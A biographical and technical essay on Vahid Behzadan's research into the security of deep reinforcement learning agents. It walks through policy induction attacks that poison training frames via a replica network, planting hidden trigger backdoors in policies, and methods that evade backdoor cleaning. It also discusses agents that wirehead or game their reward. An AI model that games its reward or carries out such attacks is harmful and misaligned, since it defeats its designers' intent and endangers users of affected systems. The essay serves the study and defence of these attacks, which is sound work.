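# Vahid Behzadan: a professional biography, from the security of deep reinforcement learning to the University of New Haven

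## Who is Vahid Behzadan, and how did he come to AI security?

Vahid Behzadan is a computer scientist who works on the security and safety of artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the University of New Haven, in Connecticut, where he founded and directs the Secure and Assured Intelligent Learning (SAIL) lab. Much of his research concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward over time. In January 2017, while Behzadan was a doctoral student, he and the computer engineer Arslan Munir released *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). It was one of the first two papers to show that an RL program that relies on a deep neural network can be misled by small changes to what it observes. The other, by Sandy Huang and colleagues, followed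 in February.

Chmiel's *Professor’s Artificial Intelligence Expertise Helps to Inform Connecticut State Policy*, a university news article from December 2023, calls Behzadan an assistant professor of computer science and data science. By September 2025, the University of New Haven was describing him as an associate professor of cybersecurity, data science, and computer and electrical engineering, so he was promoted to his present rank between those dates.

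### From radio networks to machine learning

Behzadan first trained as an engineer, earning a B.Eng. in computer and communication systems at the University of Birmingham in the United Kingdom. He then earned an M.S. in computer science at the University of Nevada, Reno, and a Ph.D. in the same subject at Kansas State University. The University of New Haven's *Faculty Research Directory* lists all three degrees without years. He received the doctorate in 2019, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vahid Behzadan* entry, with a dissertation titled "Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning". He then joined the University of New Haven, whose profile of him does not give the year of his appointment.

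In 2015 and 2016, before he studied learning agents, he worked with Shamik Sengupta and Suman Bhunia on wireless networks and radio jamming. A jammer transmits on the frequencies a network uses so that receivers cannot pick out the signal meant for them. It interferes with what a device receives, so it does not need to break into the device.

Behzadan's later attacks on learning agents have much the same layout. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, December 2017), the attacker is a "man in the middle", a network security term for someone who sits between two parties and alters what passes between them. Here the two parties are a game and the program playing it. The attacker may change the pixels that reach the program but cannot change the score or the program's internal settings. Habits of mind from his first line of work probably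 carried over to the second, but by Behzadan's own account the second began when, some years into graduate study, he came across the first papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

Those papers were recent. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described the effect in 2013, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick method for producing such inputs. By 2018 Behzadan had co-authored the technical report on CleverHans, an open-source library of these methods, alongside Goodfellow and the library's first-named author, Nicolas Papernot.

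### Who supervised the doctorate

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists one adviser for Behzadan, William Henry Hsu, a professor of computer science at Kansas State. Its page for Hsu, *William Henry Hsu*, includes Behzadan among four doctoral students, but this is the same record and not independent evidence. The database relies partly on user submissions and is incomplete. Kansas State University's *William Hsu* profile credits him with eight doctoral graduates. Those omissions don't suggest that the database has the wrong adviser for Behzadan, and the publication record is consistent with its entry. GrantForward, a research-funding service that lists academics' publications, shows Hsu as co-author of Behzadan's 2019 papers on the security of deep RL, and the two were still publishing together in 2021, on finding Twitter accounts that matter for cyber threat intelligence.

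Arslan Munir was Behzadan's co-author on the deep RL security papers of 2017 and 2018, and a reader who knew only the earlier papers would have guessed that he was also Behzadan's supervisor. Both men gave Reno as their affiliation on the January 2017 paper and Kansas State on the December one. Kansas State University's *Arslan Munir* page lists him as an assistant professor at Reno from July 2014 and at Kansas State from June 2017. These dates are consistent with Behzadan following Munir to Kansas State as a student, but they don't establish that Munir was ever his formal supervisor.

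A grant also connects the two. The December 2017 paper acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. Munir's project summary, *CRII*, lists him as the principal investigator of that grant, number 1743490, with an award date of June 1, 2017. Kansas State University's *CRII* page lists the project as running from April 2016 to March 2019 and worth $174,440. Munir moved in June 2017, so the NSF probably reissued an existing award to his new employer, which would explain why the dates look inconsistent.

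The grant was for car electronics. Munir had proposed designs for the small computers that control a modern vehicle, which had to be secure and dependable, use little energy and react in time. Research on programs that play Atari games is not closely related to that, but it fits Munir's wider field of computing hardware and "cyber-physical" systems, which are machines controlled by software. Hsu works on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning, and he joined Kansas State's Center for Information and Systems Assurance in 2018. It is probably fairest to say that Hsu was the adviser of record for the finished dissertation, and that Munir worked closely with Behzadan, and for a time provided funding, while its subject took shape.

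Behzadan's interests at Kansas State already went beyond deliberate attacks. He co-founded the K-State AI Safety Research Initiative, according to the University of New Haven's *About Vahid* profile. In 2018, he and Munir wrote a paper with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy on treating AI failures as psychological disorders.

### How a learning agent works

Readers of Behzadan's doctoral papers need some knowledge of machine learning, which the game Pong can illustrate. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. A program learning to play it isn't given the rules. At each step it receives the picture on the screen, which shows the *state* of the game, and picks an *action*, such as moving its paddle up. It receives a *reward* of plus one when it wins a point and minus one when it loses one. Researchers call such a program an *agent*. Its first moves are more or less random, and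 over many games it comes to favour the moves that tended to end in reward.

The rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation is its *policy*, for which the usual symbol is π. The best possible policy is π∗, or "pi-star". Hence the pun in the title of a survey from October 2018, Behzadan and Munir's *The Faults in Our π∗s* (2018), which lays out the formal side of all this. "Best" there means earning the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

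r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal. A point that the agent will win 50 steps from now is worth about 0.61 today if γ is 0.99, and only about 0.005 if γ is 0.9. An agent of the second kind hardly plans at all.

One way to find a good policy is to estimate how much each action is worth. Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values would need nothing else, since it could always take the action with the highest one. In the simplified form that Behzadan and Munir use, the values obey the equation

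Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning, a much older method than deep learning, starts with poor estimates and repeatedly corrects each one towards the right-hand side of the equation.

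The agent could keep its estimates in a table for a tiny problem, but Pong has far too many possible screens. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one estimate for each action. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2015 that a DQN could learn Atari games from pixels alone. They gave the network four consecutive frames because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving.

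Suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen, and the network puts the value of "up" at 0.80, "stay" at 0.10 and "down" at −0.50. The agent moves up and earns nothing yet, but the best action in the next frame has an estimated value of 0.90. With γ at 0.99, the target for "up" is 0 + 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891. The original estimate was 0.091 below this target, and training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the square of that gap. A DQN learns through a very large number of such corrections.

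Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks tended to be unstable, and the DQN includes three remedies. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which makes them poor training material, so the agent stores its experiences and learns from random batches of them (*experience replay*). The targets would also shift with every correction, so a second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, computes them. Finally, the algorithm keeps rewards between −1 and +1 to stop the estimates from growing too large. The agent also takes some actions at random, and fewer as training goes on, so that it does not settle on the first tactic that works.

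### Why small changes can mislead it

Researchers first studied adversarial examples in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, such as pictures into "cat" and "dog". For an image C that a network labels correctly, it is often possible to find a small change δ such that C + δ looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Random noise rarely does this, even when it is much stronger than δ, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. Goodfellow's technique, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a small, equal step in that direction. In the December 2017 experiments, the limit on that step was 0.004, which is about one level on the usual 256-level scale if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

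An attacker may want any wrong answer from the network or a particular one, which is usually harder to get. The fast gradient sign method requires knowledge of the network's weights, which an outsider doesn't normally have. Papernot and colleagues found that an attacker can instead train a replica on the target's observed responses, make adversarial examples for the replica, and use them on the original. This often works because adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning an input that fools one network tends to fool others that do the same task, even when their designs differ.

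In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir started from the idea that a DQN should share this weakness. Like a classifier, a DQN is a neural network that approximates a function from pictures to scores, but it scores actions instead of categories. In the Pong example, the attacker needs a faint pattern of pixels that raises the score for "down" above the score for "up". The agent then moves its paddle the wrong way, even though the ball has not moved and a person watching the screen would notice nothing.

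An attack on an agent that is still learning can do more than cause one wrong move. A classifier usually learns from a fixed set of examples with labels supplied from outside, while the DQN computes its own targets from its estimates of the screens it has seen. If someone falsifies those screens during training, the targets are also wrong, and the error can become part of the agent's policy.

Behzadan and Munir's survey distinguishes this problem from *safe RL*, the study of how to stop an agent from learning harmful behaviour when nobody is attacking it. In their example, the designers of a self-driving vehicle might prove that its policy avoids collisions, but an attacker who tampers with its sensor input could still make it crash.

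## What did his doctoral research show about attacks on learning agents?

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir described a *policy induction attack* on DQNs. The attacker alters the frames that reach the network during training, to try to make it learn a policy the attacker has already chosen rather than just make a single wrong move.

### How the attack works

The attacker starts out knowing only what kind of input the target agent takes, what it is rewarded for, and roughly how often it updates the second network that computes its training targets. They don't know the weights or the exact design, although the type of input strongly hints at the design. They can watch the game and the agent's moves, and can slightly alter the pixels but not the score. They must also swap in the altered frame before the real one reaches the agent. Behzadan and Munir suggested that outside a video game, an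 attacker might get the same effect by rearranging objects or shining a laser pointer at part of a scene.

Without the weights, the attacker has to work on a copy. Before the attack begins, they train one DQN on their own goal, which gives them the policy they want to induce. They also set up an untrained replica of the target. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker records the current frame, the target's action, the reward and the next frame.
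2. They check which action their own policy would take in the next frame.
3. They compute a small change to that frame that makes the replica give this action its highest score.
4. They train the replica on the altered frame and pass the same frame to the target.

An attacker can use the replica in place of the target because adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others. The replica also learns from the same altered frames as the target, which should keep the two roughly alike.

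The altered frames affect learning because the DQN uses them to compute its own training targets. If an altered frame in Pong gives "down" the top score while the ball is rising, the agent moves down, and the false score also enters the target for the previous move. The attacker can probably keep the attack working even if the agent starts to learn from the lost points, by recomputing the change at every step from a freshly updated replica. Behzadan and Munir acknowledged that the attack also relies on the agent taking fewer random actions as training goes on, so that it usually chooses the move with the top score in the altered frame.

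### The test on Pong

They tried this on a version of Pong with a modestly skilled computer opponent. Without interference, the DQN needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games.

The first experiment tested whether small changes to the network's input could mislead it. Behzadan and Munir saved copies of the network at intervals during training, drew 100 observations at random from its stored experience, and tried to make each copy choose a randomly selected wrong action. They used the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which concentrates on the pixels that most influence the output. The saliency method succeeded every time. The gradient method's success rate, with a fixed step size, fell by about one percentage point for every additional 100,000 observations of training.

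They then trained a second network of similar design on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the changes made for the first network also affected the second, which supports the use of a replica. But Behzadan and Munir did not report how often the second network chose the same wrong action as the first, and an attacker who wants to induce a particular policy needs those actions to match.

For the full attack, they rewarded the attacker with the exact opposite of the game's reward, so that it would induce a losing policy in the target. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed DQN, and the target kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

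Behzadan and Munir tested the attack on one game and one network architecture, and they reported the result as a plot of reward over time, with no final win rate. The plot is also hard to interpret because the attacker was still altering frames while the agent's reward was being recorded. The losses could come from a bad policy, from a reasonable policy that received false frames, or from both. The paper did not include a test of the agent on clean frames, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

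### "Pioneering" and "seminal"

The University of New Haven has used both words to describe Behzadan's work. The first word is fair if he shares it with Munir. In February 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues reported a similar weakness, with much broader evidence, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They attacked fully trained agents in four Atari games, using DQN and two other learning algorithms. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot record a change that small. Agents trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, and changes made for one agent often worked on another, even one trained with a different algorithm.

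Huang and colleagues cited the January paper as a study of interference with training and claimed to be the first to attack agents at test time, meaning after training. In their October 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir claimed the first report of test-time weaknesses for themselves, while naming both papers as the start of the subject. Each claim has some basis. The January paper had already shown that an altered frame could change a DQN's chosen action, but Huang and colleagues measured how much such changes lowered a trained agent's performance over whole games, which the January paper had not done.

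Calling the work "seminal" is a claim about influence, which is harder to support. In May 2017, Kos and Song confirmed the weakness on another algorithm in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. They described the work of Huang and colleagues as concurrent and independent. In December 2017, Behzadan and Munir wrote that Kos and Song "build on these results", but Behzadan and Munir's January paper isn't among the four works Kos and Song cited.

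### Can an agent learn its way out?

Kos and Song had also found that an attacker does not have to alter every frame. In Pong, they altered only the frames in which the agent's estimates suggested that it was close to scoring. About 120 of these alterations per game did much more harm than about 125 made at regular intervals.

In a December 2017 study, Behzadan and Munir extended partial attacks to training. They let DQN agents learn Breakout and Pong almost to their best level, then began altering each frame with a fixed probability of 20%, 40%, 80% or 100%. The attacker knew the network's weights and aimed to cause any wrong action rather than a particular one.

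At 20% and 40%, the agents' scores fell steadily and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, they didn't recover within the experiment. Behzadan and Munir attributed this pattern to experience replay, because the agent cannot adapt until its memory holds enough altered frames for the random batches to reflect the attack.

They then tested the agents on clean frames, which the January paper had not done. Agents that had recovered played almost as well as agents that had never been attacked, while those from the 80% and 100% runs played badly. So a heavy attack during training damages the policy itself, at least when the attacker knows the weights. The recovered agents also withstood a later attack on every frame better than agents trained without attacks. But the later attack used the same method and step size as the one in training, so this result doesn't show that they would have resisted a different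 one.

The study also compared two ways of making an agent explore. With *epsilon-greedy*, the usual method, a standard DQN takes a share of its actions at random, and that share shrinks over time. NoisyNet, from Meire Fortunato and colleagues at DeepMind, adds random noise to the network's weights instead. Behzadan and Munir distinguished *robustness*, which is maintaining performance under attack, from *resilience*, which is recovering from it. In the runs that recovered, the epsilon-greedy agents were more robust because their scores fell less, while the NoisyNet agents were more resilient because they began to recover in fewer iterations. When the attack came after training, epsilon-greedy did better in every case.

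Six months later, Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, proposed NoisyNet as a defence. They reasoned that noise in the weights should make changes computed on a replica less likely to work on the original agent, and lead the agent to a policy that generalises better. They tested it on Enduro, Assault and a game they listed as "Blackout", presumably Breakout. In all three, NoisyNet agents lost less performance than ordinary DQN agents, whether the attacker knew the weights or had to use a replica. Under the January 2017 training attack, the ordinary agents got steadily worse, whereas the NoisyNet agent playing Assault was almost unaffected.

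This is hard to reconcile with the December result. Both studies used nearly the same step size (1/255, or about 0.0039, and 0.004), and if "Blackout" was Breakout, their results conflict for the same game. Most of the agents in the December comparison had trained under attack, which may explain some of the difference. Chance could also have produced it, since there were only a few trained models per game. Behzadan and Munir did not discuss the conflict in the 2018 paper. NoisyNet looks promising as a defence during training, but the two studies don't establish that it protects an agent once training is finished.

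### The 2018 survey

By October 2018 there was enough work on these attacks for Behzadan and Munir to survey it. They distinguished safety, where nobody is attacking, from security, where somebody is, and pointed out that a safety measure can create a security vulnerability. For example, an external control that lets people interrupt an agent might also let an attacker manipulate it.

They divided security into three standard concerns. *Confidentiality* means keeping the agent's policy, reward function and training method secret. *Integrity* means that the agent learns and acts as its designer intended, and *availability* means that it can train or act when needed. An attacker could target the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience or the parts that carry out the agent's actions. For example, if a vehicle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, false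 GPS signals could corrupt that reward.

The survey also explains why defences for classifiers don't carry over easily to RL agents. One such defence detects tampering with training data by looking for shifts in the data, but an RL agent's data shift anyway because the agent keeps exploring. Many agents also act partly at random, so an odd move is weak evidence of an attack.

The gaps Behzadan and Munir listed included the lack of general measures of robustness, the lack of formal analysis, and the absence of any study of attacks on confidentiality. Behzadan's next papers dealt with all three.

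### Four papers with William Hsu

Behzadan and Hsu released these papers in June 2019, the year Behzadan received his doctorate. In the paper on copying policies, they call the work "this dissertation", so at least some of this material probably began as thesis chapters. All the experiments use CartPole, a standard small problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed) and earns one point per step, up to 500.

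A test with adversarial examples mixes two weaknesses: the network may process its input incorrectly, and the policy may perform badly once a wrong action has put the agent in an unfamiliar situation. To isolate the policy, Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, assumed an attacker who can always force the agent's worst action. They trained a second agent to decide when to force it, with a one-point penalty each time. "Resilience" here means the smallest number of forced actions that causes the greatest possible loss, whereas in December 2017 it meant recovery. "Robustness" is the greatest loss that a fixed number of forced actions can cause.

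They compared a DQN with two algorithms that learn a policy directly, PPO2 and A2C:

| Algorithm | Forced actions needed for near-total loss (average) | Points lost to five forced actions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 224 |

The differences in the first column are small. With only five forced actions, the gap is much larger and the DQN is clearly the weakest. It had trained for 100,000 steps, against 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO2, so the difference in training may partly explain the gap. The attacking agent learned to intervene mostly at the start of an episode, which Behzadan and Hsu contrasted with an earlier assumption that attacks work best towards the end.

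**The limits of training under attack.** In the 2017 experiments, agents recovered at an attack probability of 40% but not at 80%, which suggested a threshold somewhere between. In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019), Behzadan and Hsu argued that the threshold should be 50%. When an experience starts from an altered observation, it biases the corrections a DQN makes to its estimates. For that bias to shrink during training, genuine experiences must make up a growing share of what the agent samples. Behzadan and Hsu wrote that this requires an attack probability below 50% if the agent samples evenly and the attacker will accept any wrong action, but they did not derive this step in detail.

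The CartPole results followed the same pattern as the Atari games, with quick recovery at probabilities of 20% and 40% and none at 80% or 100%. At the higher rates, performance briefly improved and then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began, which is how long it took to overwrite the agent's memory of 50,000 experiences. This fits the explanation from 2017. None of these experiments used a probability near 50%, so the exact threshold remained a prediction.

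The same paper proposes a more economical way to train. Existing methods altered all observations with equal probability, though some mistakes matter far more than others. Under *adversarially-guided exploration*, the agent tries harmful actions more often when it explores, in proportion to

exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) / ε]

where ε starts high and falls during training. In the earlier Pong example the values were 0.80 for "up", 0.10 for "stay" and −0.50 for "down". With ε at 1, the agent would explore "up" about 15% of the time, "stay" 30% and "down" 55%. In this way it gets practice at recovering from its worst moves.

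An attacking agent did less damage to a policy trained this way and needed more interventions. It also had not settled on a strategy after 100,000 training steps, while against an ordinary DQN it settled on one at around 90,000. The margin is narrow, and the evidence comes from one small problem.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, asked whether an outsider could copy an agent just by watching it. They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations of each target and trained an imitation on them with an existing method for learning from demonstrations. They then used the imitation to plan when to force wrong actions on the original. Even with 1,000 observations, the target lost at least 477 of its 500 points. Behzadan and Hsu concluded that attacks become less efficient with fewer observations. This was true for the DQN, where the number of forced actions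 rose from 7.12 to 10.55. For A2C and PPO2, however, the attack based on 1,000 observations needed fewer forced actions than the one based on 5,000, though it did slightly less damage.

For this first attack, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the attacker could always force the action they wanted. In a second experiment, they dropped that assumption and used adversarial examples made for the imitation. With 5,000 observations of the DQN, the examples changed the original's action on about 175 of the 500 steps in an episode. With 1,000 observations, the examples changed it on only 3. A usable attack of this kind therefore needed a much better copy. Behzadan and Hsu suggested that an agent could choose at random among actions of nearly equal value to make itself harder to imitate, but they did not test this defence.

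A thief may also take the network itself. *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) describes a way for an owner to recognise a stolen copy. Behzadan and Hsu trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, but used a secret environment for one episode in every ten. The secret environment had four states that cannot occur in CartPole, with the cart and pole outside their permitted ranges. The correct action in each state led to the next, in an endless loop, and a wrong action ended the episode. The watermarked DQN scored the full 500 in both environments. Three policies without the watermark also scored 500 in CartPole, but less than 3 in the secret environment.

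The design shows that the idea works, but a loop this short would be poor evidence of theft. If an unmarked policy chose at random between two actions in each of the four impossible states, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing. A longer loop would fix that but require more training. Behzadan and Hsu did not test whether the mark remains after a thief retrains the network.

They saw that the technique could also hide a trigger in a self-driving policy, so that a certain sequence of observations causes harmful actions. Ordinary testing might miss the trigger. The same mechanism could let authorised people halt an agent that would otherwise resist being switched off.

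### The field since then

Attacks of this general kind still work. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learn by imitating demonstrations, including recent designs such as Diffusion Policy, and found most of them highly vulnerable. Changes designed to attack one algorithm also worked against others, as Huang and colleagues had found for RL agents in 2017.

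Hidden triggers have become a separate research topic. In a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) describes three ways to plant a trigger without controlling the whole training process. An attacker can corrupt the component that stores the agent's experience, edit the weights after training, or flip bits in the computer's memory while the agent is running. The attacks evaded leading methods for cleaning a compromised agent. Vyas also built a detector that monitors the network's internal activity instead of its inputs. The experiments were limited to Atari games and a simple grid world.

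*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025), which cites Behzadan and Hsu's 2019 paper, proposes a way to watermark the policies of physical robots so that an observer could detect the mark from a distance.

Researchers have developed more defences, but the problem remains unsolved. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work published since 2021 and groups attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or the policy. Training under attack remains one of the main defences, alongside methods that try to detect altered inputs. The survey lists generalisation and computing cost among the unsolved problems, both of which Behzadan had encountered by 2019. Wu and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep RL, although Behzadan and Munir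 had released one seven years earlier, which is slight evidence, from one survey, against calling his work "seminal".

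## Can AI failures be treated as psychological disorders?

In 2018 Behzadan also began writing about AI agents that go wrong without being attacked. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed that researchers should model, diagnose and treat harmful behaviour in AI much as psychiatrists do with mental disorders. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with the broad abilities of a person. The proposal draws on earlier work by Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, on machines that cheat their own reward systems.

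### The argument from complexity

Engineers can sometimes prove which states a machine can reach and whether they can steer it away from the bad ones. Behzadan and colleagues argued that AI was becoming too complex for this because it was approaching a "complex adaptive system", in which many parts adjust to one another and the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. The human brain is hard to understand for the same reason, so researchers study people at several levels, from neuroscience up to sociology and criminology. Behzadan and colleagues chose psychiatry because it shares AI safety's practical aim of finding and correcting harmful behaviour.

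They defined a disorder broadly, as a change in a mind's thinking and behaviour that harms its long-term objectives or the society around it. By that definition, almost any AI system that acts against its designers' values has a disorder. They also listed four signs that clinicians look for: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction and danger. Distress is hard to apply to a machine, but the proposal doesn't depend on machines being able to suffer.

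The argument gives a good reason to study AI at a higher level than its weights, but a weaker reason to choose the level psychiatry uses. Psychiatrists can apply what they learn from one patient to the next partly because people share a biology. AI systems differ from one another much more than people do, so a category that fits a game-playing agent may be of little use for a language model. Engineers can also do things that psychiatrists can't, such as copying an AI system and rerunning its history with one detail changed.

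### Modelling, diagnosis and treatment

As the first step of their agenda, Behzadan and colleagues wanted mathematical models of each disorder and simulated environments where researchers could produce it on purpose and watch it develop. They thought RL offered a head start because neuroscientists already used its algorithms to model schizophrenia and the effects of drugs on learning. They also wrote that the brain's dopamine system had inspired those algorithms. The mathematics is shared whichever came first, but the neuroscientist Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the opposite order. He writes that the learning theory was already successful in computer science when Read Montague and colleagues recognised its error signal in recordings of dopamine cells.

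Diagnosis has two steps. The first is to detect abnormal behaviour by looking for statistical deviations, much as security software looks for intruders on a network. The second is to classify the behaviour, which requires a catalogue like the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Behzadan and colleagues wanted the catalogue to contain experimentally verified disorders, such as addiction or anxiety in RL agents, with criteria that both people and programs could read. An examiner could gather further evidence by questioning the agent directly, inspecting its internal states (their equivalent of a brain scan) or switching it into a debugging mode, which they compared to hypnosis. Behzadan and Munir pointed out in their survey later that year that detection is harder in agents that explore.

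Treatment is for agents that their operators can't simply shut down or reset, or that have learned things worth keeping. One option is to retrain the agent in controlled scenarios, much like behavioural therapy. The other is to alter its reward signal from outside, much like medication that acts on dopamine or serotonin. Behzadan and colleagues warned about side effects, such as that deleting a set of harmful experiences from an agent's memory might cause worse behaviour than the original fault.

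The paper contains no experiments, and its basic comparison was not new. Behzadan and colleagues credited Yampolskiy and another researcher, Hutan Ashrafian, with earlier arguments that AI could develop mental disorders. The paper's own contribution was a programme of technical work, which the group began with addiction.

### Wireheading

The link between addiction and AI came from *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014). The term "wireheading" goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The rats kept pressing, lost interest in food and water, and would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Yampolskiy used the word for any agent triggering its reward system directly, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. His classic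 human example was drug use, and he extended the idea to counterfeiting money and cheating in exams.

Yampolskiy had few examples from machines. The best came from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. One rule did nothing but find highly rated rules and list itself among their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. Yampolskiy also described an agent that discovers a simple action with an immediate reward and repeats it endlessly, never reaching its real goal. He suggested that a similar bug might cause some human compulsions, which is already close to the 2018 proposal.

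*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses "wireheading" in a narrower sense, to mean that an agent short-cuts its reward sensor. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) uses the broad sense, in which an agent pursues reward in ways that conflict with the system's long-term objectives. The agent in that paper's experiment wireheads only in the broad sense, because it never interferes with its own reward signal.

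### The Snake experiment

In the video game Snake, a player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Each seed it eats makes it one cell longer, and the game ends when it hits a wall or its own body. Behzadan and colleagues added a second item, a "drug". A healthy seed earned 20 points. The drug earned *k* times as much and made the snake *u* cells longer, so it gave a larger immediate reward but made the rest of the game harder.

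The grid measured 8 by 8 cells, and the snake began with a length of 4. The agent used Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network, and a discount factor of 0.9. Behzadan and colleagues compared three settings. In each, they trained an agent 20 times for up to 22,000 iterations, and they repeated each test 100 times.

| Setting | Drug's reward relative to a seed (*k*) | Cells added by a drug (*u*) |
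|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 8 |

The baseline agents scored clearly higher than those in the other two settings, both in training and afterwards. The lower-scoring agents levelled off during training, and in testing they ate slightly more drugs than healthy seeds. Behzadan and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards quick rewards, but they also called the difference "not significant" and suggested that the agents might have settled on a mediocre strategy that better exploration would fix.

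That second explanation seems more likely. The drug in the third setting was worth four times as much as in the second, yet the agents ate similar amounts of it. Agents with a compulsion should have responded to the higher reward, whereas an agent that ate whichever item was nearer would produce roughly the reported result. The lower scores don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a single drug in the third setting lengthens the snake from 4 cells to 12, which makes a collision more likely whether or not the agent has a compulsion. A drug that added length but earned nothing would have been a useful control, but the experiment did not include one.

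### Checking the condition for addiction

The paper also derives a condition under which addiction is certain to appear. Suppose the snake can eat either a drug or a healthy seed on its next move. Write r for the reward from a seed, γ for the discount factor, and V(drug) and V(seed) for the value of the position that follows each choice. Behzadan and colleagues count the agent as addicted if two things are true:

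V(drug) < V(seed)

k·r + γV(drug) > r + γV(seed)

In words, the drug leaves the snake in a worse position, and the agent prefers it anyway. The second line rearranges to

(k − 1)·r > γ[V(seed) − V(drug)]

The right-hand side is largest when the drug leaves the snake with nothing to gain and the seed leaves it with the best possible future. The best possible future, by their estimate, is one seed for every cell that the snake does not already fill. On a grid of n² cells with a starting length of L, that is worth r(n² − L). Addiction is therefore guaranteed if

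(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

Here n² − L is 64 − 4, or 60. With γ at 0.9, k − 1 must be more than 54, so k must be more than 55. Behzadan and colleagues wrote that they chose k = 6 to satisfy this condition, but 5/0.9 is about 5.6, less than a tenth of the required 60. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019) repeated the mistake in the conference version of *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with the same condition and the same claim about k = 6.

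The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent could still become addicted at k = 6. None of the three settings tests the prediction, although the paper presents the experiments as verifying it.

A sensible test would also be hard to run. A second condition requires u to be greater than k, so that filling the grid by eating drugs earns less than filling it by eating seeds. With k = 56 and u = 57, which satisfy both conditions, the first drug would lengthen the snake from 4 cells to 61 on a 64-cell grid and earn 1,120 points. A perfect game on healthy seeds earns 1,200. An agent that took the drug would collect nearly all the available points in one bite, so it would be odd to call its behavior an addiction.

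The threshold is so high because the estimate of the best possible future ignores discounting. Suppose a snake eats a seed every fifth move. With γ at 0.9, all its future seeds together are worth only about 1.6 seeds today, so an agent maximizing discounted reward would be correct to choose a drug worth six seeds, even if the snake died immediately afterwards. Behzadan and colleagues defined the objective of the game as the total score with no discounting, but they trained agents with discounting that gives very little weight to points more than a few dozen moves away.

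### A disorder or a badly set reward?

Behzadan and colleagues described their analysis as an extension of the model of human addiction in Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In that model, the brain learns from the gap between the reward it expects and the reward it gets, and dopamine carries this error signal. As predictions improve, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain receives a positive error signal no matter how well it predicts the drug's effects.

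In one of Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1.0 and an extra signal of 0.025 that learning could not cancel. If the learning rate were 0.1, each dose would add at least 0.0025 to the value of seeking the drug, so 400 doses would add at least 1.0, as much as the ordinary reward. The value keeps growing with use in the simulation, but Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that it grows without limit in a real brain, and showed that a version in which dopamine gradually loses its effect behaves similarly.

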